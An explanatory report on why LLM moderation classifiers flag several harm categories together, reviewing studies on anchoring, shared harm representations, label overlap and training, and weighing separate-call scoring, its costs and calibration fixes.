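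The experimental methods apply to multi-label classifiers better than the numerical results do. Hu and colleagues made text worse in one quality and checked whether the scores for other qualities fell. A moderation team could similarly add a single harm, such as a threat, to otherwise harmless posts and check whether the classifier also starts flagging them for hate or self-harm. As with the deleted sentences, the team would first need to confirm that the classifier detects the threat.

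## What could make a model's labels move together?

A moderation model that wrongly flags a violent threat for self-harm may have carried over its answer on violence, reacted to the post's general nastiness, or misread a single word. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, rewriting the policies would do little to fix an error caused by the order in which the model gives its answers.

The five main possible causes are earlier answers influencing later ones, a single internal judgment of harm, words that several categories share, overlapping definitions, and training. Several could act at once, and much of the evidence comes from tasks other than labelling harms.

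### Earlier answers influence later ones

An LLM generates text in small pieces called tokens. It calculates the probabilities for each new token from everything before it, including its own answers. When one call covers several categories, an earlier "yes" for hate is therefore part of the model's input when it labels violence.

The effect of one answer on the next could produce a strong correlation by itself. In an earlier example, a classifier wrongly flagged 100 of 1,000 harmless posts for hate and 100 for violence, and 60 posts got both flags. The same figures would result if every post had a 10% chance of a wrong hate flag, and the model then flagged violence 60% of the time after a "yes" for hate and 4.4% of the time after a "no". The false-positive rate for violence would be 10% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 4.4%), and phi would be 0.56, even if no post looked more harmful than any other.

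Earlier judgments seem to influence LLM judges. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score chosen at random between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight models gave clearly lower average scores than they did when the prompt left out this information. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B.

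For labels to move together, an earlier "yes" must affect later labels differently from an earlier "no", and the evidence on this is mixed. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it saw a prior score, but the probability of the digit 4 in its score was nearly the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarization task, its score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score. All the prior scores were below the pass mark of 4, so the experiment could not compare the effect of a passing score with that of a failing one.

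A second test used labels instead of scores, which is closer to moderation. GPT-4.1 sorted messages from a company's messaging campaigns into compliant, drifting and prohibited. The researchers took 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label, presented as the earlier result. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, and its agreement with that wrong label rose from 11% to 19%, so nearly all the added errors matched the label in the prompt. On 222 other messages, which the older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of the mistakes when it wasn't shown the older label and 11% when it was.

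However, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only whether a judgment in the prompt can influence the next judgment on the same question, and they show that it can. The influence may not extend to other categories. A model might reasonably give some weight to a previous verdict on whether a message is prohibited, but a hate label is much weaker evidence of self-harm.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found a similar effect in the probabilities behind a model's answers. Six small, older models estimated figures such as the percentage of United Nations members that are Asian, after a prompt that mentioned either 10 or 65. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%. The higher number raised the expected answer by a median of 7.17 percentage points across the models. A shift like this could matter to a moderation team that uses probabilities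 as scores, even when the written label stays the same. But the prompts asked whether the true figure was above or below the number, which gave the models an explicit reason to use it.

If earlier answers affect later ones, the order of the categories should matter. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), LLM judges scored stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, with the criteria in varying order. In 58 of 60 tests, the average score for a criterion depended on its position, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-3.5 agreed less with experts on coherence when it scored coherence later. Still, a judge could give lower scores towards the end of a list regardless of its earlier answers, and average scores don't show whether one score influenced another.

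Researchers could test this more directly by writing the answer for hate into the model's output and letting the model continue. They could then compare how often it flags violence on the same post after "yes" and after "no".

### One label can crowd out the others

Earlier answers can also make later labels less likely. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*. They had Llama 3 models list the emotions in tweets and Reddit comments, and the moral values in other Reddit comments. Each time a model began a new label, they recorded the probability of every label it could have chosen.

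Larger models, and those with extra training, usually gave one label a probability near 100% and the rest almost nothing, including labels that the model generated next. This is partly because the probabilities for the next token must add up to 100%, so a model can't give both "anger" and "disgust" 95% at the same point, however clearly a tweet expresses both.

When the models listed another emotion after the first, it was often not the runner-up from the first step, even though one would expect the runner-up to come next. On SemEval, a set of tweets of which 86% express two or more emotions, this happened in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that mostly have one label, the range was 22% to 50%.

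In at least 78% of the SemEval cases in which a model skipped its second most probable emotion, it never generated that label. The instruction-trained 70B model skipped this label 48% of the time, and 79% of the labels it skipped never appeared. It therefore left out its second most probable emotion in roughly 38% of the cases in which it continued the list.

The order of the labels in the prompt may explain some of this. The standard prompt listed the emotions alphabetically, and 96% of the 8B models' predictions followed that order. When the prompt listed the labels in reverse, 72% of predictions followed the reversed order. A model that follows alphabetical order has already written or skipped "anger" by the time it writes "joy", no matter how probable "anger" was.

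Ma and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it generates the next one. In the 8B models, a token from an earlier label received on average roughly ten times as much attention as a token from the input text, although the much longer input received about 80% of the total. The models therefore seem to use their earlier labels, but attention alone doesn't show whether those labels make another label more or less likely.

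If harm lists work in the same way, a moderator that answers "unsafe" and then "S10" would often miss a second real harm. A harmless post would also be less likely to get several wrong codes. If the format instead required a "yes" or "no" for every category, hate and violence would no longer compete for probability, but the answer on hate would still be in the context when the model answered on violence. The same model could therefore under-report second harms when it writes a list and over-report them when it has to answer for every category, so a correlation measured with one format may not hold for the other.

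### One judgment of harm behind every label

A model might instead form a single internal estimate of how harmful a post is and use it for every category, much as a human rater might rely on a general impression. This would help explain why models confused harmful intent with harmful instructions even in separate calls, although shared words could also explain this. Researchers have looked for such an estimate inside the models.

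At each layer, a model represents a prompt as thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict a property, such as whether a prompt is hateful. The weights define a direction, and prompts that lie further along it get higher scores. If the probes for hate and violence have nearly the same direction, anything that raises one score also raises the other.

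Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, on Llama 3.1 8B. A single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the 55 sets of probe weights in every layer except the second-to-last. If the sets of weights are similar in size, two probes would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

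The choice of training data could have produced this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence for a single judgment of harm. Shah and colleagues trained each of the 55 probes to separate ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones, and they used the same ten harmless prompts every time. The hate probe therefore learned how hateful prompts differ from harmless ones, without ever having to distinguish hate from violence.

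The choice of comparison texts can greatly change the measured similarity between two concepts. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how LLMs represent pain, reports a similarity of 0.12 between one of its pain directions and its fear direction. The researchers had defined that pain direction by contrast with other sentences, including ones about fear. When they defined both directions by contrast with the same neutral sentences, the similarity rose to 0.58.

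The common direction in Llama affects its behaviour. When Shah and colleagues shifted the model's internal state away from harm along that direction, an automated method for bypassing its safeguards succeeded 50% of the time, down from 94%. But responding safely requires only detecting that a request is harmful, whereas a moderator has to identify which harm it contains. The model's representations also contained more information than the common direction captured. After the researchers removed each probe's direction from those representations, new probes could still identify the harmful prompts accurately.

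Two other studies found that models represent different harms differently. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a readout for ten harm categories using only harmful prompts, so a general signal of harm could not tell the categories apart. The readout's average AUROC, the probability that a random prompt with a given harm scores higher than a random prompt without it, was 0.937, where chance is 0.5. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived risk scores for seven categories from the internal states of three models. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.739 to 0.857, so the scores distinguished the harms, but far from perfectly.

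These results are hard to reconcile with a model that has only one number for harm, but they are compatible with one in which each category's score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that harm. Among harmful prompts, the specific parts could still separate hate from violence quite well. On a harmless but ugly post, the general part would raise all the scores together and might push several over their thresholds.

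*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes a mixture of this kind. One internal feature responded to "virtually every harm category", while others distinguished kinds of harm by the action involved, the way the request framed it or the type of content. The general feature's contribution was diluted because many other features covered the same categories. A model may not use the specific information it has when it writes a label, so probes alone can't establish how it reaches its answers.

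The general signal may not cover every kind of danger either. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), the directions for harmful content and for unsafe use of software tools were nearly unrelated through most layers of two models. But those two differ much more than hate and violence do, so the result is only weak evidence against a signal shared by several categories of harmful text.

If a general judgment of the post makes the labels move together, an ugly post should get higher scores even for harms that have little in common, such as fraud and self-harm. The effect should also persist when the model scores each category in a separate call.

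### Words that several categories share

A model may react to words such as "kill" that often occur in several kinds of harmful text. OpenAI's early classifier may have done this, since it gave high scores for both hate and violence to texts containing "black". This can happen without any general representation of harm, because the same word can raise each category's score separately.

Probes for harmful requests react to how a prompt sounds. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested such probes on four families of models. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes did clearly better than a method that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes only classified prompts as harmful or not, so the study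 can't show whether such prompts would get several labels at once.

Much of the information needed to identify a type of harm seems to be available early in the model's processing. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the readout for ten categories averaged 0.903 at the model's first block of layers, compared with 0.937 at the best block. Individual words may account for much of that early success. Words specific to one category help a classifier tell the categories apart, but a word common to several would raise the scores for all of them.

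Shah and colleagues also listed the ten highest-scoring words for some of their probes. The probes for weapons and data theft shared nine of the ten. This is weak support for the idea of shared words, because the nine include "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", which have no obvious link to either harm. The overlap is also not independent evidence, since two probes with nearly the same direction tend to score the same words highly. It may show only that ten examples per category were too few.

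Carefully changing the wording of posts could distinguish this cause from a general judgment of harm. "I could murder a sandwich" contains a violent word but no threat, while "I know where your daughter goes to school" can be a threat without any violent words. A moderator that relies on shared words should give the sandwich post wrong labels, all of which should disappear when "murder" is replaced with "eat". One that relies on a general judgment of harm should be more likely to add extra labels to the post about the daughter.

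### Overlapping or vague definitions

Sometimes the policies themselves make labels move together because their categories overlap. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes the categories of Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's moderation model for images and text. The category for non-violent crimes includes weapons crimes, but chemical, biological and other indiscriminate weapons also have their own category. Sexual assault comes under sex-related crimes, although it also seems to fit the definition of violent crimes, which covers unlawful violence towards people.

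A post offering nerve agent for sale could correctly get both the non-violent crimes label and the indiscriminate weapons label. The two harms would truly co-occur, but a benchmark that records only one harm per post would count the second label as an error.

Vague definitions may also make labels move together. If a policy forbids "abusive content" without saying what counts as abuse, a model may rely on its general sense of what is harmful. When LLM judges of text quality received no definition of a criterion, they still gave related scores, as if they had a default standard. If a classifier relies on a general judgment of harm, that judgment would be the immediate cause of the correlation, but a clearer policy might still reduce it.

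When two categories have overlapping definitions, the overlap should mainly affect those two labels. It might explain why a model confuses hate with harassment, but not why it also labels an insult as self-harm. Scoring each category separately wouldn't help, because each prompt would still contain an overlapping definition. It could even make the confusion worse, because the model could no longer compare the two definitions.

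### Training

Some moderation models, such as Llama Guard, are trained to output "safe" or "unsafe" before naming any category. This format alone can produce correlated errors. Suppose a model wrongly calls 10% of harmless posts unsafe. After "unsafe", it adds the hate code 40% of the time and, independently, the violence code 40% of the time. Each category then has a false-positive rate of 4%. Both codes appear on 1.6% of harmless posts, ten times the 0.16% expected if the two errors were independent across all harmless posts, and the correlation between them (phi) is 0.375.

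In this example, the ratio of observed to expected double flags is one divided by the share of harmless posts the moderator calls unsafe. If that share fell from 10% to 1%, the ratio would rise from 10 to 100. A more accurate moderator of this type could therefore make far fewer wrong flags, but with stronger clustering among them. If the prompt lists only one category, the verdict and the label become the same decision, so this source of correlation disappears unless training has taught the model to answer "unsafe" to any kind of harm.

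A model could also learn a halo effect from human annotators. A model trained on human labels learns to predict what annotators would mark. If annotators tend to add a hate label to violent posts, the model may learn to do the same, and a test against labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem.

The evidence for this is indirect. In the experiment with separate groups of essay raters, scores correlated more strongly when the same people rated every trait, and the human scores in Sunkavalli's audit also had residual correlations. Both results concern essays, and annotators may be better or worse at separating harm categories than raters are at separating essay traits.

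Models can pick up labelling habits from examples. When Ma and colleagues varied the share of multi-label examples among the ten in the prompt, the share of answers with several labels changed roughly in step. The models learned this from the prompt rather than from training, and the result concerns how many labels they gave, not which ones they gave together. Training on labels doesn't always encourage joint labels, since fine-tuning (further training on examples) strengthened the tendency to favour one label at a time.

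Researchers could test whether human halo passes to a moderator by training two copies of the same model on the same posts. One copy would learn from annotators who judged every category, and the other from a different group of annotators for each category. If the first copy's errors were more strongly correlated, the annotators' labels would be the likely cause.

### What each cause predicts

In Sunkavalli's essay test, using separate calls roughly halved the median residual halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, which fits the idea that earlier answers influence later ones. The remaining correlation could come from causes that separate calls don't remove, or from real links between the criteria that the statistical model didn't capture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested LLM judges with joint and separate calls and reached the same main conclusions with both, but it compared accuracy,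 which can stay the same while the correlation changes.

Shuffling the categories for every post may not reveal the influence of earlier answers on later ones. That influence would remain but be spread over more pairs of categories, so the average correlation might hardly change. Comparing two fixed orders would be more informative, because only the labels that moved to a later position would be influenced by new answers.

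The table shows the change in correlation between labels expected from each cause acting alone. The last column covers only the studies described so far.

| Cause | Categories scored separately | Order shuffled for each post | Definitions sharpened | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers raise later ones | Disappears | Evens out across pairs | Little change | Separate scoring: yes, on essays, where the correlation fell. Order: only its effect on average scores |
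| One judgment of general harm | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless the old wording was vague | Separate scoring: partly, since confusion between harm criteria occurred in separate calls |
| Words that categories share | Little change | Little change | Falls only if the model applies the new wording | Separate scoring: partly, by the same result |
| Overlapping definitions | Little change or a rise | Little change | Falls | No |
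| "Unsafe" verdict before the categories | Falls, if each verdict concerns one category | Little change | Little change | No |
| Halo in the training labels | Little change | Little change | Little change without new labels and retraining | No |

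## Does scoring each category separately help?

Scoring each category separately seems to make LLM judges' scores less correlated, at least on essays. Its effect on accuracy depends on the model and the task, and no published study seems to have measured whether it reduces false flags on harm categories. Each outcome needs its own test because a change that improves one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

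### One question per call

Scoring the chess post separately takes five calls. In the first, the model receives the general instructions, the hate policy and the post, and answers yes or no. The second call starts a new context with the violence policy, so the model never sees its answer on hate. Ordinary code then combines the five answers into a row such as 1, 0, 1, 0, 0.

Each call should include the category's exclusions as well as its definition. A model given only the hate policy can't compare it with the harassment policy, so the hate policy needs to state that abuse of a group defined by a hobby doesn't count as hate.

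Scoring each category in a separate call stops one answer from influencing the next, but models have confused harmful intent with harmful instructions even when scoring them separately. Separate calls should therefore remove some of the excess correlation between labels, but probably not all of it.

### Does the correlation fall?

The best evidence that separate scoring helps comes from the essay audit. After the main study, Sunkavalli had the six judges in the cheapest price tier score 125 essays again, with one call for each of the exam's five competencies (3,750 calls in total). As mentioned earlier, median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Five of the six judges improved.

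The test was exploratory, since Sunkavalli added it after the pre-registered analysis. It covered three of the four judges that showed the most halo, and none of the Claude Sonnet or Opus models, which had less halo to reduce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a residual halo of 0.15 when it scored all five competencies in one call, so changing the judge might have helped about as much as separating the calls.

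Some of the drop could also be noise, since more random error in the separate scores would make them less correlated even if the judge distinguished the competencies no better. To halve the correlation by itself, the added error would have to make up nearly half of the residual variance, which seems like a lot for one prompt change. Sunkavalli did not report whether the separate scores agreed better with the human scores, which would have helped to settle this.

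Feuer and colleagues found less support for separate scoring. They had judges rate correctness, conciseness and style in separate prompts and compared the results with those from a joint prompt. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed largely the same. Feuer and colleagues concluded that joint scoring had not caused the failures they found, including the near-identical rankings on different criteria.

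That conclusion is reasonable for rankings. If scoring correctness and style together produced nearly identical rankings, and scoring each alone hardly changed them, then the separate rankings must also be similar. But these chatbots differed so much in ability that almost any procedure would produce similar rankings. The result is therefore little evidence about whether separate scoring would help with a single post that is violent but not hateful.

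For a moderator, the change in scores may matter more than the stable ranking, because a flag depends on whether a score crosses a fixed threshold. Sunkavalli found a related effect when 11 judges gave essays one overall score instead of five competency scores. Depending on the judge, the scores became harsher or more lenient by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A platform that switches to separate calls can't assume its old thresholds still work.

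### Are the labels more accurate?

The largest comparison found little overall difference in accuracy between judging criteria separately and judging them together. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested three fast, low-priced models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models checked 1,021 texts, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, against a total of 5,003 criteria. They judged each criterion in its own call in one run and a text's whole rubric at once in the other.

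Separate calls were less accurate than joint calls by 1.5 percentage points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Most of the gap comes from one set of learner essays. On those essays, Luna matched the human score 14.1% of the time with separate calls and 20.0% with joint calls. Gemini matched it 29.8% of the time with separate calls and 35.9% with joint calls. Without the essays, separate calls were slightly more accurate for Luna and Gemini and slightly less accurate for DeepSeek.

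Even on the essays, joint scoring may not have helped the models tell the qualities apart. Luna and Gemini both marked the essays too harshly, but were somewhat less harsh when they saw the whole rubric. Luna's accuracy rose on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. A general shift in severity could produce this pattern by moving some scores closer to the human ones and others further away.

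Two of the nine sets used yes-or-no criteria, which makes them the closest to moderation. In one, the models checked chemistry answers for required points, and in the other they checked health advice for expected behaviours. Joint and separate calls differed by at most 2.2 points for any model, and Rao and Callison-Burch classed all six comparisons as practically equal.

The two procedures had similar accuracy but gave different verdicts on 24.3% of criteria for Luna, 22.6% for DeepSeek and 11.6% for Gemini. Some of this is ordinary variation, because repeating identical joint requests for a sample of texts changed 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of verdicts, respectively. Beyond that variation, switching procedures seems to have changed about one verdict in ten for Luna and DeepSeek, and about one in 30 for Gemini. The errors could therefore have become more or less clustered while their total stayed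 the same, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure this.

Two other studies compared the procedures on emotions, moral values and offensive language. For separate scoring, *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* gave Llama 3 70B one label per prompt and asked whether it was "reasonable" for the text. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to label Polish texts for 24 qualities, either in one structured answer or through 24 yes-or-no questions. The table shows the most relevant F1 scores.

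| Model | Labels | One call | One call per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Emotions (GoEmotions) | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B | Moral values | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Offensive | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Vulgar | 0.548 | 0.591 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hurtful | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| PLLuM 8B | Offensive | 0.855 | 0.808 |
| PLLuM 8B | Vulgar | 0.822 | 0.707 |
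| PLLuM 8B | Hurtful | 0.821 | 0.798 |

The hate speech result seems the most relevant to moderation, although each post in that dataset has only one correct label. A joint prompt lets the model compare the labels and choose the best one, while separate questions allow it to accept several or none. Some of the drop from 0.58 to 0.47 may come from losing that comparison. The loss would matter less where several harms can apply to the same post.

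The Polish results depend on the model. Asking about each label separately raised F1 on 21 of the 24 labels for Gemma but on only 14 for PLLuM, which did worse on all three labels closest to harm categories. The reference labels may also have favoured joint scoring. They came from DeepSeek-V3, which judged all 24 in one answer, and people checked only a small sample. If DeepSeek's judgements showed halo effects, a model that separated the labels better would have scored lower for it.

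Models may become less accurate as a joint prompt asks more questions. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, asked eight models to code tweets on one, four, ten or 25 variables at a time. With up to ten variables, accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the single-variable result for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 variables, it fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points for seven models and by 15.5 for GPT-5-nano.

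Prompt length doesn't explain the drop, because a four-variable prompt padded to the same length did as well as the ordinary one. However, the joint prompts had the advantage of containing 28 worked examples, while the single-variable prompts had between four and 12. A scheme with 25 harm categories, such as Roblox's, might therefore gain more from separate calls than one with five.

### Are there fewer false flags?

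Lower correlation can increase the number of harmless posts that get a flag. In the earlier example with 100 wrong flags each for hate and violence, joint scoring put both wrong flags on 60 posts, and separate scoring did so on 32. The number of posts with at least one wrong flag would rise from 140 to 168, even though neither category's false-positive rate changed.

The effect grows with the number of categories. In the five-category example, only 5% of harmless posts are flagged when the errors fully coincide. If separate scoring made the errors independent, each category's false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% to keep that share the same. A platform that suspends accounts after three flags would still benefit from less clustering, but one that blocks a post after any flag could block more harmless posts.

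Separate questions could also raise the false-positive rates themselves. A prompt that asks only about self-harm may suggest there is reason to suspect it, whereas a list of five categories makes it clear that most won't apply. A model given a joint list also tends to leave out a second label, so asking about each label directly could produce more wrong flags as well as more right ones.

The evidence on whether separate scoring helps is indirect. The moderation models that judged harmful wording in a separate call over-flagged it in two datasets, but that study had no joint prompt for comparison. Ma and colleagues asked whether a label was "reasonable", which is arguably an easier test to meet than whether it applies. That might explain the lower F1 on moral values, but F1 also falls when a model misses labels, and they did not report missed labels and wrongly applied ones separately.

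The wording of the question can matter more than the number of calls. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) tested several versions of a one-label question on LLaDA, a model that fills in missing words rather than writing strictly left to right. On Reuters news articles, asking whether a subject was the article's main topic gave a micro-F1 of 80.5, compared with 60.6 for asking whether the article expressed it. That 19.9-point gap is larger than any difference between joint and separate calls in the table above. Asking "Does this post contain violence?" could likewise give different results from asking "Does this post break the violence policy?", since a news report might contain violence without breaking the policy.

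A team could measure the effect on harmless posts by changing only the number of policies in the prompt and keeping each policy's wording fixed. If the false-positive rate for self-harm were higher when the model saw only that policy, asking about it alone would be making the model more likely to answer "yes". The impossible category suggested earlier would be a further check, since every "yes" to it would be wrong.

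### Cheaper changes to a joint prompt

Better definitions have the most supporting evidence. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested an automated system that researches a harm category on the web and drafts a detailed policy for it. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, these policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen 2.5 7B. F1 rose most for violence, harassment and self-harm, where short definitions left more room for interpretation, and hardly changed for sexual content.

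Similarly, *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that accuracy rose on average as the policy became more detailed, but by different amounts in different categories. Neither study separated the effect of exclusions from that of extra detail, or measured whether errors became less correlated.

Specific exclusions, such as a rule that abuse of a hobby group isn't hate, may work better than a general warning not to mix categories, because they give the model something definite to check. Feuer and colleagues' joint prompt told judges not to mix criteria and to justify each rating briefly, but the rankings on different criteria were still nearly identical.

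A yes/no checklist goes further and splits a policy into smaller questions. For hate, the questions might be "Does the post attack a group?" and "Does the policy protect that group?" For the chess post, the answers are yes and no, so the code doesn't assign the hate label. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which binary checklists improved agreement. The earlier study of hate speech questions also offers some support, because its models were generally stricter on specific questions than on the overall "hate speech" label. Checklist errors can still cluster, as they did when Claude Haiku 4.5 checked science answers.

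Another option is to require the model to quote the passage that justifies each flag. Code can then confirm that the passage appears in the post, and a reviewer can see when the model has used the same words to justify several labels. No study seems to have tested whether this reduces joint false flags. It would probably help least when a post contains a salient phrase, since the model could quote "Chess players are vermin" to support an incorrect hate label.

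The evidence for shuffling the categories is weaker. Shuffling may only spread the influence of earlier answers over more pairs of categories, and random order made little difference to Kim's human raters. Running the prompt twice, with the categories in opposite orders, would at least identify the labels that depend on the order, using two calls instead of five.

Operators who can read the model's probabilities can also score each label without extra calls. Ma and colleagues had the model write its usual list of labels, then took each label's highest probability at any point in the list. This gave an F1 of 0.63 on moral values, better than either the ordinary list or separate questions. On emotions it scored 0.39, the same as the ordinary list.

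### What separate calls cost

Five calls usually cost less than five times as much as one, because each contains only one policy. Suppose the instructions have I tokens, the text has T, each policy has P, and there are K categories. The number of input tokens is then:

joint scoring = I + T + K × P

separate scoring = K × (I + T + P)

Scoring K categories separately uses (K − 1) × (I + T) more input tokens than scoring them jointly, where I is the number of tokens in the instructions and T the number in the text, because separate scoring repeats the instructions and the text but not the policies. With 200 tokens of instructions, a 100-token post and five policies of 300 tokens each, joint scoring uses 1,800 tokens and separate scoring uses 3,000.

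Prompt caching reduces the cost further. When several requests begin with identical text, a provider can store its processing of that text and charge less to reuse it. Langner and colleagues put the label at the end of the prompt, so all 24 questions about a text could reuse the processing of both the instructions and the text.

That order isn't always the cheapest for moderation, where the policies may be much longer than the post. If the policy comes first, the provider can reuse it for every new post. The table shows the input cost as an equivalent number of full-price tokens, assuming that reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that the instructions and any policies placed first are already cached.

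| Arrangement | 100-token post | 4,000-token conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, no caching | 1,800 | 5,700 |
| Separate, no caching | 3,000 | 22,500 |
| Joint, policies first | 270 | 4,170 |
| Separate, policy first | 750 | 20,250 |
| Separate, text first | 1,740 | 7,200 |

With caching, separate calls are cheapest with the policy first for short posts and the text first for long conversations. Caching also makes joint scoring cheaper, so separate calls can become more expensive relative to joint scoring even as their actual cost falls.

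Output often costs more than input, especially if the model reasons before answering. In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, separate scoring needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. The models wrote an explanation for every criterion under both procedures, so much of the output cost was the same. Most of Luna's saving from caching came from the fixed instructions, because each request put the criterion before the text and the cached text was almost never reused.

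Separate calls can also be faster, because a platform can send them at the same time and wait only for the slowest. In *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (2025), six parallel calls took about 38% less time than one combined call, but used 2,751 input tokens instead of 807 and 1,270 output tokens instead of 518. The judge wrote out its reasoning on each quality, so splitting up a long answer saved time. A moderator that writes only "yes" or "no" would gain much less. Sending every call at once can reduce the saving from caching, because the text isn't available for reuse until one call has processed it.

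A platform can make fewer calls by grouping related categories. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used three calls for nine labels to fit enough examples into each prompt: one for sexual content, one for graphic content and self-harm, and one for intolerance, rudeness and threats. Grouping might also reduce halo effects, though the study did not test this. The model can still compare categories that are easy to confuse, such as rudeness and threats, but its answer about threats can't influence its answer about self-harm because they come from separate calls.

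Screening posts first saves even more. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using small, fast classifiers to find content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model to review what they find. If a screen passed 10% of posts to five separate checks, each post would get half a check on average instead of five.

However, a single screen shared by all categories would bring back some of the clustering, because all the wrong flags would fall on the harmless posts it sent on for scoring. The same thing happens when a model writes "unsafe" before naming any categories. A separate screen for each category would reduce this problem, as long as the screens didn't all send on the same posts.

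## Can calibration and per-category thresholds correct it?

Calibration and per-category thresholds can reduce over-flagging, but they can't correct for a general impression of a post that raises its scores for several harms at once. Correcting for that requires comparing the scores with one another, which risks also removing correct flags for harms that really occur together.

All of these methods adjust scores a classifier has already produced, so the operator doesn't have to retrain the model. They require human-labelled posts and a score for each category. A moderation model that outputs only "unsafe" and a list of codes doesn't directly provide those scores.

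### Getting a score for each category

Praharaj and Kasundra compared three ways to turn a model's token probabilities into category scores. Suppose a moderation model has a 60% chance of writing "unsafe" about a post. After "unsafe", it has a 50% chance of listing only S1 (violent crimes), a 30% chance of listing S1 and then S10 (hate), and a 20% chance of listing only S10. If it always writes the most probable next token, its answer will be "unsafe" and S1.

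The conditional probability of S1 is its probability at the point where the model writes it, which is 80%. The joint probability multiplies this by the probability of the tokens before it, which gives 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Neither method gives S10 a score, because S10 isn't in the answer. The marginal probability of a code is the total probability of all the answers that contain it, which is 48% for S1 and 30% for S10.

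A real model has too many possible answers to add up, so Praharaj and Kasundra followed only the most probable tokens at each step and dropped any path with a probability below one in ten million. They tested the scores on texts that LLMs wrote to break several rules at once, and on BeaverTails, a public set of prompts and chatbot responses. The table shows the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

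| Model | Synthetic texts, conditional | Synthetic texts, marginal | BeaverTails, conditional | BeaverTails, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.777 | 0.906 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.876 | 0.934 | 0.677 | 0.809 |

Joint probabilities did about as well as conditional ones. Marginal probabilities were better in every case, probably because they also score categories that the written answer leaves out. The labels themselves improved less. For Llama Guard 3, F1 rose from 0.701 to 0.768 on the synthetic texts and from 0.418 to 0.449 on BeaverTails. The synthetic set contained no harmless texts, so it can't be used to test whether marginal scores reduce false flags on them. Marginal probabilities also take more time to compute because the method follows many possible answers.

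When the model gives its verdict before the category codes, marginal scores can still move together, because each score is the probability of "unsafe" multiplied by the probability of that code given "unsafe". If a harmless post looks dangerous enough to raise the probability of "unsafe" from 10% to 60%, every category's score rises sixfold unless the probability of its code given "unsafe" also changes.

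Some services hide token probabilities. *Safety-Flag* could not obtain them for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, for example. An operator can instead ask the model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10. For the six general-purpose models in the benchmark, these ratings were closer to the models' accuracy than token probabilities were, but worse at identifying which answers were likely to be wrong.

### Temperature scaling

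A score is well calibrated if about 80% of the posts that score 80% really contain the harm. Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. It converts a probability p into log odds, divides by a number T, and converts the result back:

new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Labelled examples determine T. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%.

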